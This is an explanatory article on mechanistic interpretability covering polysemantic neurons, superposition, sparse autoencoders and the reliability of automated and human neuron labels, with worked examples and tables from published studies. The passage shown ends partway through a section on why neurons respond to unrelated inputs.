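# Polysemantic neurons, feature splitting and the search for the right unit in neural networks

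## Neurons, features and sparse dictionaries

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, what procedure it uses to get from input to output. Nobody writes that procedure by hand. It results from training, which adjusts a very large number of weights until the outputs are good. To explain the network, researchers have to decide what parts to divide it into. For some years the obvious choice was the single artificial neuron. Since about 2023 many researchers have preferred the units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's internal numbers. Both choices have problems, and researchers still disagree about whether there is a correct way to divide a network at all.

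### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called its *activation vector*, for every image or, in a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word). A *neuron* is one coordinate of this vector. In a layer of 512 neurons, the activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one of the axes.

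A *direction* in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, such as 0.8 of one neuron plus 0.6 of another. Multiplying each coordinate of an activation vector by its weight and adding the results gives how far the vector points along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one coordinate.

In some parts of a network, this special case deserves no special attention, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we apply any invertible linear map to the vectors by which a language model represents words, and undo the map in the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something else. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a function treats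 the axes differently from other directions, and training may line up meaningful properties with them as a result. In these layers, it at least makes sense to ask what a single neuron stands for.

A *feature* is a meaningful property that the network represents or uses, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or the fact that a passage is in French. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and advised against settling on any of them too early. The one they had in mind as they wrote was, roughly, a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

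Most of the field also assumes that features correspond to directions. On this view, an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly that feature is present. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

Researchers have two standard ways to test for a feature. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on labelled activation vectors to predict a chosen property. If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer contains the information, but the network may not use it, as Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*. To test use, researchers turn to *ablation*, in which they remove one unit's contribution from the activation vector, let the rest of the network run, and measure how the output changes. The result can mislead,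 because another part of the network may compensate for the loss, or the edited vector may be unlike anything the network normally produces. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "the account predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of that scale, while claims near the top require an intervention.

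### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single coherent property and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that it fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether it was responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share, they optimised images to excite it as much as possible. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared quality.

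Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In a small one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The cat-and-car neuron is polysemantic because its triggers don't belong together, not just because they look different. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires for dog heads whether they face left or right. The network detects the two orientations separately and then combines them, but the neuron still represents one property. Whether a neuron's triggers belong together is as much a human judgement about concepts as a fact about the network.

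Polysemanticity matters because explaining a network requires combining explanations of its parts. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues note that nobody can consider these individually.

### Superposition

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are almost perpendicular, and the hypothesis is that networks use these to represent the extra features.

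Shi and colleagues draw three arrows of length one in a plane, from a common point and 120 degrees apart. Each arrow stands for a feature, and any two overlap by −½. Suppose that only the first feature is present, with strength *t*. Measuring the activation vector against the three arrows gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. The two negative numbers are *interference*, false readings caused by the overlap. A ReLU sets them to zero and leaves the correct values, *t*, 0 and 0. Three features can therefore share the plane's two dimensions without error, provided that only one is present at a time. If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from the one in which no feature is present.

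The hypothesis therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that any one feature is absent from most inputs. Many properties of text and images seem sparse in this sense. For example, most sentences have nothing to do with Korean or HTTP requests. When few features are active at once, a network can gain more from representing extra features than it loses to interference between them.

Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, whereas polysemanticity concerns how those directions are oriented relative to the neuron axes. A neuron can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap.

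### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network designed to do this. It takes in activation vectors from one place in the model under study and learns to rebuild each vector from a few building blocks, called *latents*, chosen from a large set called its *dictionary*.

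Write $x$ for an activation vector with $n$ coordinates, and $m$ for the number of latents. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ has one row per latent. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with $x$ and adds the corresponding entry of the bias $b^{\text{enc}}$, which shifts the threshold at which the latent becomes active. The ReLU then sets negative results to zero. The output is a list of $m$ nonnegative numbers, and latent $i$ is active on this input if its number $f_i(x)$ is positive.

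The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes, and $b^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the decoder adds every time. Training adjusts all these weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

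$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher picks.

The three arrows show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose an SAE has three latents that write exactly those directions, and the activation vector is $t$ times the first arrow. The latent activations $(t, 0, 0)$ reconstruct it perfectly, but so do $(t+s,\ s,\ s)$ for any positive $s$, because the three arrows add up to zero. All of these solutions have zero reconstruction error, but only the first identifies the feature. The penalty is $\lambda t$ for the first solution and $\lambda(t+3s)$ for the others, so the first has the lowest total loss.

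The penalty also pulls every active latent slightly below its correct value. If one latent is active at level $f$ and its correct value is $t$, the loss is $(t-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = t-\lambda/2$. The SAE could also reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all activations and lengthening all the $d_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every $d_i$ at length one. Later designs deal with the shrinkage by changing how the SAE achieves sparsity. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* largest activations on each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets any activation below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents instead of the size of their activations.

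Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries before choosing the rather weak sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model, so the features it extracts are at least of a kind that the next layer could extract too.

### Dictionary size and L0

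An SAE's *dictionary size*, or width, $m$, is the number of latents available, and its *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. The user chooses the dictionary size directly, and in a TopK SAE also chooses L0. In the other designs, L0 depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty, which the user adjusts by trial and error to reach a particular L0.

The range of choices is wide. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 latents up to 131,072. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with the same $\lambda$ throughout. Five of them:

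| Dictionary size | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest but uses only about nine more of them on a typical token. The reconstructions keep improving down the table, and none of these numbers identifies one row as the right size. No other simple score does either. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory.

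### A latent is not a feature

Many papers call the units of an SAE "features". *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, treats feature, activation, neuron and dimension as interchangeable terms. This is convenient, but it obscures the central question of which unit is the right one for understanding a network.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features, which belong to the model under study, from *latents*, which belong to the SAE. Each latent has an encoder part that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it writes when it does. The paper proves that two latents can write the same direction without ever firing on the same input, and that two latents can always fire together while writing orthogonal directions.

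Researchers therefore have to check whether a given latent captures a feature. Training rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and the loss doesn't measure whether those latents are meaningful. If two features always occur together in the data, training for reconstruction won't separate them. Zhao concludes from ambiguities like this one that an SAE provides a candidate coordinate system that researchers still have to test. One feature may also be spread over several latents. A latent that fires on some French text is not enough to show that the SAE found a feature for French.

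### The hope for canonical units

Leask and colleagues give a name to what many researchers were hoping for. They call a set of units *canonical* if it meets three conditions:

- It is *unique*: there is one such set, with no rival versions.
- It is *complete*: it includes all the features that an explanation of the network needs.
- It is *atomic*, or indivisible: no unit in it breaks down into smaller ones.

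Neurons were the first candidates, along with attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another in a language model. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* traces early doubts about neurons to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, who found the neurons of a vision model no easier to interpret than random mixes of neurons. Olah and colleagues, who reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, held instead that the typical neuron (or, in some cases, another direction) is understandable. They compared their position to the beginnings of cell theory in biology. Their first claim, which they offered as deliberately speculative, was that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks". They already knew about the cat-and-car neuron, and hoped that one might "unfold" a network to separate each mixed neuron into pure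 ones.

Elhage and colleagues then gave a reason to look beyond neurons. If superposition is real, the network's features are directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and researchers have to find those directions. They could try to train models without superposition, or learn a dictionary of features from a model after training. The Anthropic group behind this work tried both, but gave up on the first approach after finding that neurons could stay polysemantic even when training had eliminated superposition. The second approach led to the sparse autoencoder of 2023.

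Researchers then hoped that latents, rather than neurons, would be the right unit. Bricken and colleagues wrote of a "basic set" of meaningful directions from which more complex ones are built. They took no side on whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models was evidence for the former. Leask and colleagues read the same work as conjecturing that an SAE with a large enough dictionary might find the true features. If so, dictionaries beyond a certain size should all return the same features.

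## How neuron labels are made and why they mislead

Researchers use much the same method to find out what a neuron or a latent stands for. They run a large collection of texts or images, the *corpus*, through the network and record how strongly the unit fires on each item. They keep the few items with the highest activations, the unit's *top-activating examples*. Someone looks for what these have in common and writes it down as the unit's label, for example "days of the week". Since 2023, a language model has often done this step. Some researchers then score the label by giving it to a language model, without the activations, and asking the model to predict how strongly the unit will fire on new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score.

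Some automatic methods label a neuron from very few images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, point out that MILAN, a method for image networks, looks at 15 images per neuron, which was 0.03% of their test set. CLIP-Dissect, a similar method, looks at 100.

Every step of labeling a neuron can go wrong. A corpus contains only some kinds of text, and the strongest examples in another corpus may look different. Keeping only the top examples discards all the weaker ones. People are good at finding patterns, including accidental ones. Labels in ordinary language are vague, and a score based on a few very strong examples and a few random ones can miss a label's mistakes on examples of intermediate strength.

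### The BERT interpretability illusion

Researchers at Google discovered the problem with the corpus by accident. They were looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found plenty with one corpus, but many of the meanings disappeared when they tried a second. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes how neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each corpus, although the network was the same. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron fired most strongly on ones about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences had characters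 taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the three corpora above and a random sample of Wikipedia, 624,712 sentences in total. BERT puts a marker token at the start of every sentence, and they represented each sentence by the final-layer activation vector at that token, which has 768 coordinates. They picked 25 of the 768 neurons and 33 directions at random, and took the ten sentences that scored highest on each. As a baseline, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators read each set and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

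| What the annotators read | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern | Sentences fitting the pattern, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The last column covers only the sets in which annotators found a pattern. Across the four corpora, each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

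The second row of the table is much more damaging to the method than that last number, which might just mean that BERT's neurons are polysemantic and that neuron 221 really does respond to songs, dates and things in pockets. A random direction mixes all 768 coordinates with randomly drawn weights, so there is no reason to expect training to have given it a meaning. Annotators still found patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as they did for neurons, and the patterns were just as strong. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore hardly any evidence that the neuron stands for something, because an arbitrary direction would probably have shown a clear theme too. The comparison with random sentences, 80% against 14%, makes the method look good only because it doesn't test whether neurons show clearer patterns than arbitrary directions.

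The study used too few sets to rule out a difference of as much as twenty percentage points between the true rates for neurons and random directions. The coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector also don't come directly from a ReLU or similar function, so there was less reason to expect the axes to be special there than in some other layers. An informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested that the illusion occurs in those layers too.

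Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy, so the four corpora occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not be related to those furthest along it in another.

The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. To test this, the researchers measured how closely the distances among a direction's top ten sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The match was better for directions in which annotators had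 seen a pattern (0.026 on their overlap measure, against 0.010 for the others).

The third cause is variation among annotators. The six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction, so some of the patterns probably depended more on who was reading than on the sentences.

A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top activations. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left those sentences out, so they didn't explain it.

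They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. It happened in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is far more than chance would produce. Even in one corpus, five groups fall into order by luck only 1.7% of the time. Reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence has many properties and the ten may share one that has nothing to do with the direction. They recommend checking every interpretation on several corpora.

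### Precision and recall of a label

Using several corpora doesn't help with the second step, in which researchers keep only the top of the list. Suppose a neuron fires on 10,000 tokens in some corpus. A researcher reads the 20 strongest, finds that all of them come from legal contracts, and labels the neuron "legal contracts". If the label fits only 10% of the other 9,980 firings, it fits 20 + 998 = 1,018 of the 10,000, or about 10%, even though it fits every example the researcher read.

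The label can also be wrong because it covers tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire. Suppose the corpus contains 2,000 tokens from legal contracts, and the neuron fires on 1,018 of them. The top-activating examples can't show that it fails to fire on the other 982, since they include only tokens on which it fired.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure the two kinds of error separately. They treat a label as a prediction that the neuron will fire on everything that fits the label and on nothing else:

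$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{items that fit the label and make the neuron fire}}{\text{items that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{items that fit the label and make the neuron fire}}{\text{items that make the neuron fire}}$$

The contract label has a precision of 1,018/2,000, or 51%, and a recall of 10%. It's easy to improve one by making the other worse. The label "any text" has a recall of 100%, because it covers every firing, but its precision is low unless the neuron fires nearly all the time. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. For the contract label it is 0.17.

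Some papers swap the meanings of precision and recall because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, instead of treating the label as a prediction about the neuron. In these papers, precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, which Huang and colleagues call recall. By this definition, the contract neuron has low precision.

### Labels written and scored by language models

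Reading examples by hand is slow, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated it. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read five text excerpts on which a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts, token by token. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the actual ones.

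OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the "vast majority" of its 307,200 explanations scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's responses. The method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes a neuron by a graph of the tokens and contexts that trigger it, found a similar decline across the layers of a single model. Its graphs predicted neurons' behavior well in the first two layers, but precision and recall generally fell in deeper ones.

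Huang and colleagues then checked OpenAI's labels for 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To measure precision, they had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

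The labels carry some information about the neurons, since their average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. But these were the highest-scoring labels from a collection in which most did badly, and they still missed half of the firings.

How can a label score above 0.8 and be this inaccurate? Part of the answer lies in the examples used for scoring. According to Huang and colleagues, there were only ten per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision on these two years is 50%. The score can expose the mistake only if "2001" turns up among the five random excerpts, and if a proportion $p$ of excerpts contain it, the chance of that is

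$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 99.5% chance that the label won't be tested on one. Bricken and colleagues similarly argue that a unit that rarely fires will be silent on most random excerpts, so the score mainly measures whether the label can distinguish very strong activations from zero, and moderate activations hardly affect it.

The choice of examples seems to matter more than the choice of correlation as a measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests how well 17 ways of scoring neuron labels identify the correct label in two sizes of GPT-2. Ordinary correlation ranked first for both sizes, while a version marked "T&R", apparently for top and random examples, ranked fifteenth.

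Even with perfect examples, researchers would still have to agree on what a label means. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it's unclear whether this covers question marks. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the explanations. A neuron for "pizza and related food items" might respond to all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Vague labels are hard to refute because a generous judge can make them fit almost any firing. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations.

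They also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set supposed year neurons to the values they take when the year is 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had much more effect, though it took hundreds of them. GPT-4's labels were therefore a poor guide to which neurons the model uses for a concept.

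### Several labels for one neuron

If a neuron has several unrelated meanings, no single short label can be both precise and complete. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each neuron in an image classifier with a weighted list of concepts, such as one that begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the neuron's activation on an image, they estimate the probability that each concept is present, multiply it by the weight and add the results. They fit the weights to activations on all training images, including weak activations, and use at most ten concepts per neuron. This can reveal meanings that don't appear in the images that activate a neuron most strongly. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, neuron 136 responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals.

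*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presented a method that writes five descriptions for each neuron in a language model. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, spaced evenly by rank so that they aren't all from the very top. It converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning and groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the neuron most strongly.

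To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. They report the AUROC, the probability that a text written to fit the description activates the neuron more than a random text does. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. They tested neurons in two models and SAE latents in two others, including some from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

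| AUROC | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma Scope latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The paper emphasises the first row, but choosing the best of five descriptions after seeing their scores would help any method, even one whose descriptions differed only by luck. The average is a better test, because if a neuron has five meanings and PRISM has found them, all five descriptions should do well. On GPT-2 XL the average roughly matches the score of OpenAI's single explanations, and on Llama it is barely better than guessing. PRISM seems to find at least one good description for many neurons. But it always produces five, even for a neuron with one meaning, and the user has to work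 out which to believe. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of clusters, the best description improved and the average got worse.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of meanings vary and tests the descriptions as they are written. One language-model agent reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes a broad explanation that includes every plausible cue. A second agent breaks this explanation into separate conditions, and a third groups those that mean roughly the same thing. A fourth rewrites each group's description over about five rounds, and after each round it sees how well the new wording predicts the neuron's activations.

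NeuronScope found about 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Liu and colleagues examined, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting with feedback raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer tested. In one layer of Qwen3, it rose from 0.489 to 0.589. The baseline is the same system without the rewriting, so the gain is evidence that feedback helps, but little evidence about whether splitting a neuron into several meanings improves predictions. The counts also depend on how the agents split and group conditions, so I wouldn't read much into Llama's neurons having twice as many meanings as Gemma's.

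PRISM and NeuronScope both still start from strong activations, so a meaning that appears only when a neuron fires weakly, like the dogs of neuron 136, can escape them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, cover the whole range. Their method, NeuronLens, requires texts that already have labels, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or science and technology. For each category, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activation on the texts in that category, and assigns the category the range

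$$[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma].$$

The researcher picks $\tau$. Haider and colleagues found that the activations for one category roughly follow a bell curve, so $\tau = 1$ covers about 68% of them and $\tau = 2$ about 95%. A wider range includes more of the category's own texts but also more from other categories, which is the same trade-off between recall and precision.

In Llama 3.2 3B, texts near the centre of one neuron's science-and-technology range were about microprocessors, while those near its upper edge mixed technology with business, such as Wi-Fi subscription plans. To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to remove one category from models without affecting the others. Suppressing neurons only when their activations fell in that category's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories than suppressing the same neurons entirely. On Llama,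 it did up to 14 points less.

This is good evidence that activation strength carries information that a single label omits, but weaker evidence about what the neurons mean. The ranges for different categories overlap, heavily in early layers and completely for some neurons. NeuronLens also can only divide a neuron's activations among the categories in the dataset. A neuron that responded to long sentences, for example, could get a "sports" range if sports reports in that dataset had shorter sentences than the other articles.

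### Weak activations of dictionary latents

Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce this problem by providing units that each have one meaning. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the examples that activate them most, so when Bricken and colleagues evaluated latents, they divided each unit's activations into 11 evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum and drew examples from all of them. An annotator scored each interval without knowing whether the unit was a neuron or a latent. When they had Claude predict activations from labels, half of the examples also came from across the range.

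Latents fit their labels much better than neurons did, but less well when their activations were weak. The clearest example is a latent that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the latent is barely active.

So three in four of the latent's weakest firings are on something other than Arabic script. But Arabic script is still almost 200 times as common among the weakest firings as in the data overall, which means they aren't random. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the latent's direction may be at a slight angle to that of the feature it should capture, which would cause inconsistent behaviour mainly at low activations. They also accept that some of the weak firings may reflect polysemanticity.

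Sometimes the test is at fault instead. Another latent fires on DNA sequences, and at low activations it often disagreed with a simple program that recognised DNA by its four letters. The latent was right in all but two of the disagreements the researchers sampled. For example, the program had missed sequences containing spaces. Still, as with neurons, their label for the Arabic latent would have been too generous if they had looked only at the highest activations. Latents can also fail to fire on cases that their label covers, which Huang and colleagues would call a failure of precision and which has a separate cause.

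### Do strong activations matter most?

One could object that low recall matters little if a unit affects the output mainly when it fires strongly. A label that fits the strong activations would then capture what is important, even if it misses the weak ones.

Bricken and colleagues argue along these lines for a language model with only one layer, where a latent's effect on the scores for the next token is nearly proportional to its activation. If we weight the Arabic latent's firings by their strength, most of the total comes from Arabic text. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic both where the latent fired strongly and where it fired about half as strongly, with larger effects where it fired more strongly. For models with more layers, they say the argument rests on conjecture, since later layers can amplify a small difference or be unaffected by a large one.

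Another problem with the argument is that weak activations are numerous, so together they may outweigh the strong ones even if each has a small effect. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they had activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes, whether for better or worse. On average, the top 0.2% of images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, the top 2% for 10%, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%.

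An image in the top 0.2% of activations therefore has more than seven times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of these images that their share of the total effect is tiny. The invented contract neuron's top 20 examples are likewise 0.2% of its firings. If those 20 carried 1.5% of its effect, and the label fitted them and 10% of the remaining effect, the label would account for about 11% of the neuron's effect, only slightly more than the 10% we get from counting firings.

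The reply is stronger for later layers. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer. A label that fit all of that top 10% would therefore explain a substantial part of what a late neuron does, but the labelling methods that look at 15 or 100 images check far fewer. Oikarinen and Weng's measure may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because it counts every tiny change in either direction, including changes that are effectively noise.

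Another experiment avoids that problem by counting only changed predictions. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activations of neurons in an image network into five bands and masks one band at a time. Masking a band changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions. Masking the highest activations, which an earlier labelling method tries to explain, changed 12.9%. These are totals for each band, so a weak band may have a large effect only because it contains many activations, but the network's predictions clearly depend on it.

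Both experiments are on image classifiers, and the balance could be different in language models, where many units are inactive on most tokens. A label that fits only the strong activations is enough for some uses. Someone who wants to detect Arabic text, for example, can set the threshold at an activation of 5 and be right 98% of the time. But a full account of what the latent contributes to the model's output has to explain the weak activations too, and "Arabic script" is the right label for only a quarter of the weakest.

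## Why one neuron responds to unrelated inputs

Some neurons can only be described with a list, even if someone reads all their activations, including the weak ones. One neuron near the output of ResNet-50 fires for lipstick and wild boars, another for hedge mazes and toy terriers, and another for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes these examples from work by Dreyer and colleagues. Such neurons have several possible explanations, which call for different remedies. If the network has too few neurons for its features, a wider network should help. If the training objective rewards mixing features in one neuron, or the mixing is an accident of training, extra neurons may not help much. Some of these neurons may instead respond to a single property that their inputs share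 but nobody has thought of.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what makes a neuron fire, while superposition is a hypothesis about how many features a layer represents and how it arranges them. A list of the inputs that make one neuron fire therefore can't establish superposition. Many researchers still talk as if the two were the same, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls polysemanticity "a consequence of superposition".

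Shi and colleagues show the difference with two features and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron, so the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each neuron's value now depends on both features. The layer still has a dimension for every feature and the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly. In a layer like this, researchers only need to find the right rotation, not a dictionary with more latents than dimensions.

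If two feature directions overlap, at least one neuron must have some weight on both features. Overlap means that the dot product of the directions isn't zero. The dot product is a sum with one term per neuron, so at least one term is nonzero, which requires that neuron to have weight on both features.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* attributes polysemanticity in general to the fact that the same space can be described in different coordinates. This is a good explanation for layers where no axis is special. But in a layer with a ReLU, training somewhat favors aligning features with neurons, so we still need to explain why they often don't align.

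### Too few neurons

A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs because its layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Sharing neurons this way causes few errors when features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, where each feature is present on a proportion $p$ of inputs, independently of the other. The network could store one feature and always treat the other as absent, which gives an average of $p$ errors per input. Or it could write +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, and use two ReLUs to read positive and negative values separately. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network misses both, giving an average of $2p^2$ errors per input. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors than dropping a feature whenever $p$ is below one half. For features present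 on 1% of inputs, the average is 0.0002 errors with sharing and 0.01 without it.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on problems of this kind and varied how rare and how important the features were. Some features got their own dimension, some shared dimensions, and the rest were not represented. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a simpler model, in which sharing can lower the loss only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that is either present or absent passes this threshold if it occurs on fewer than about 21% of inputs.

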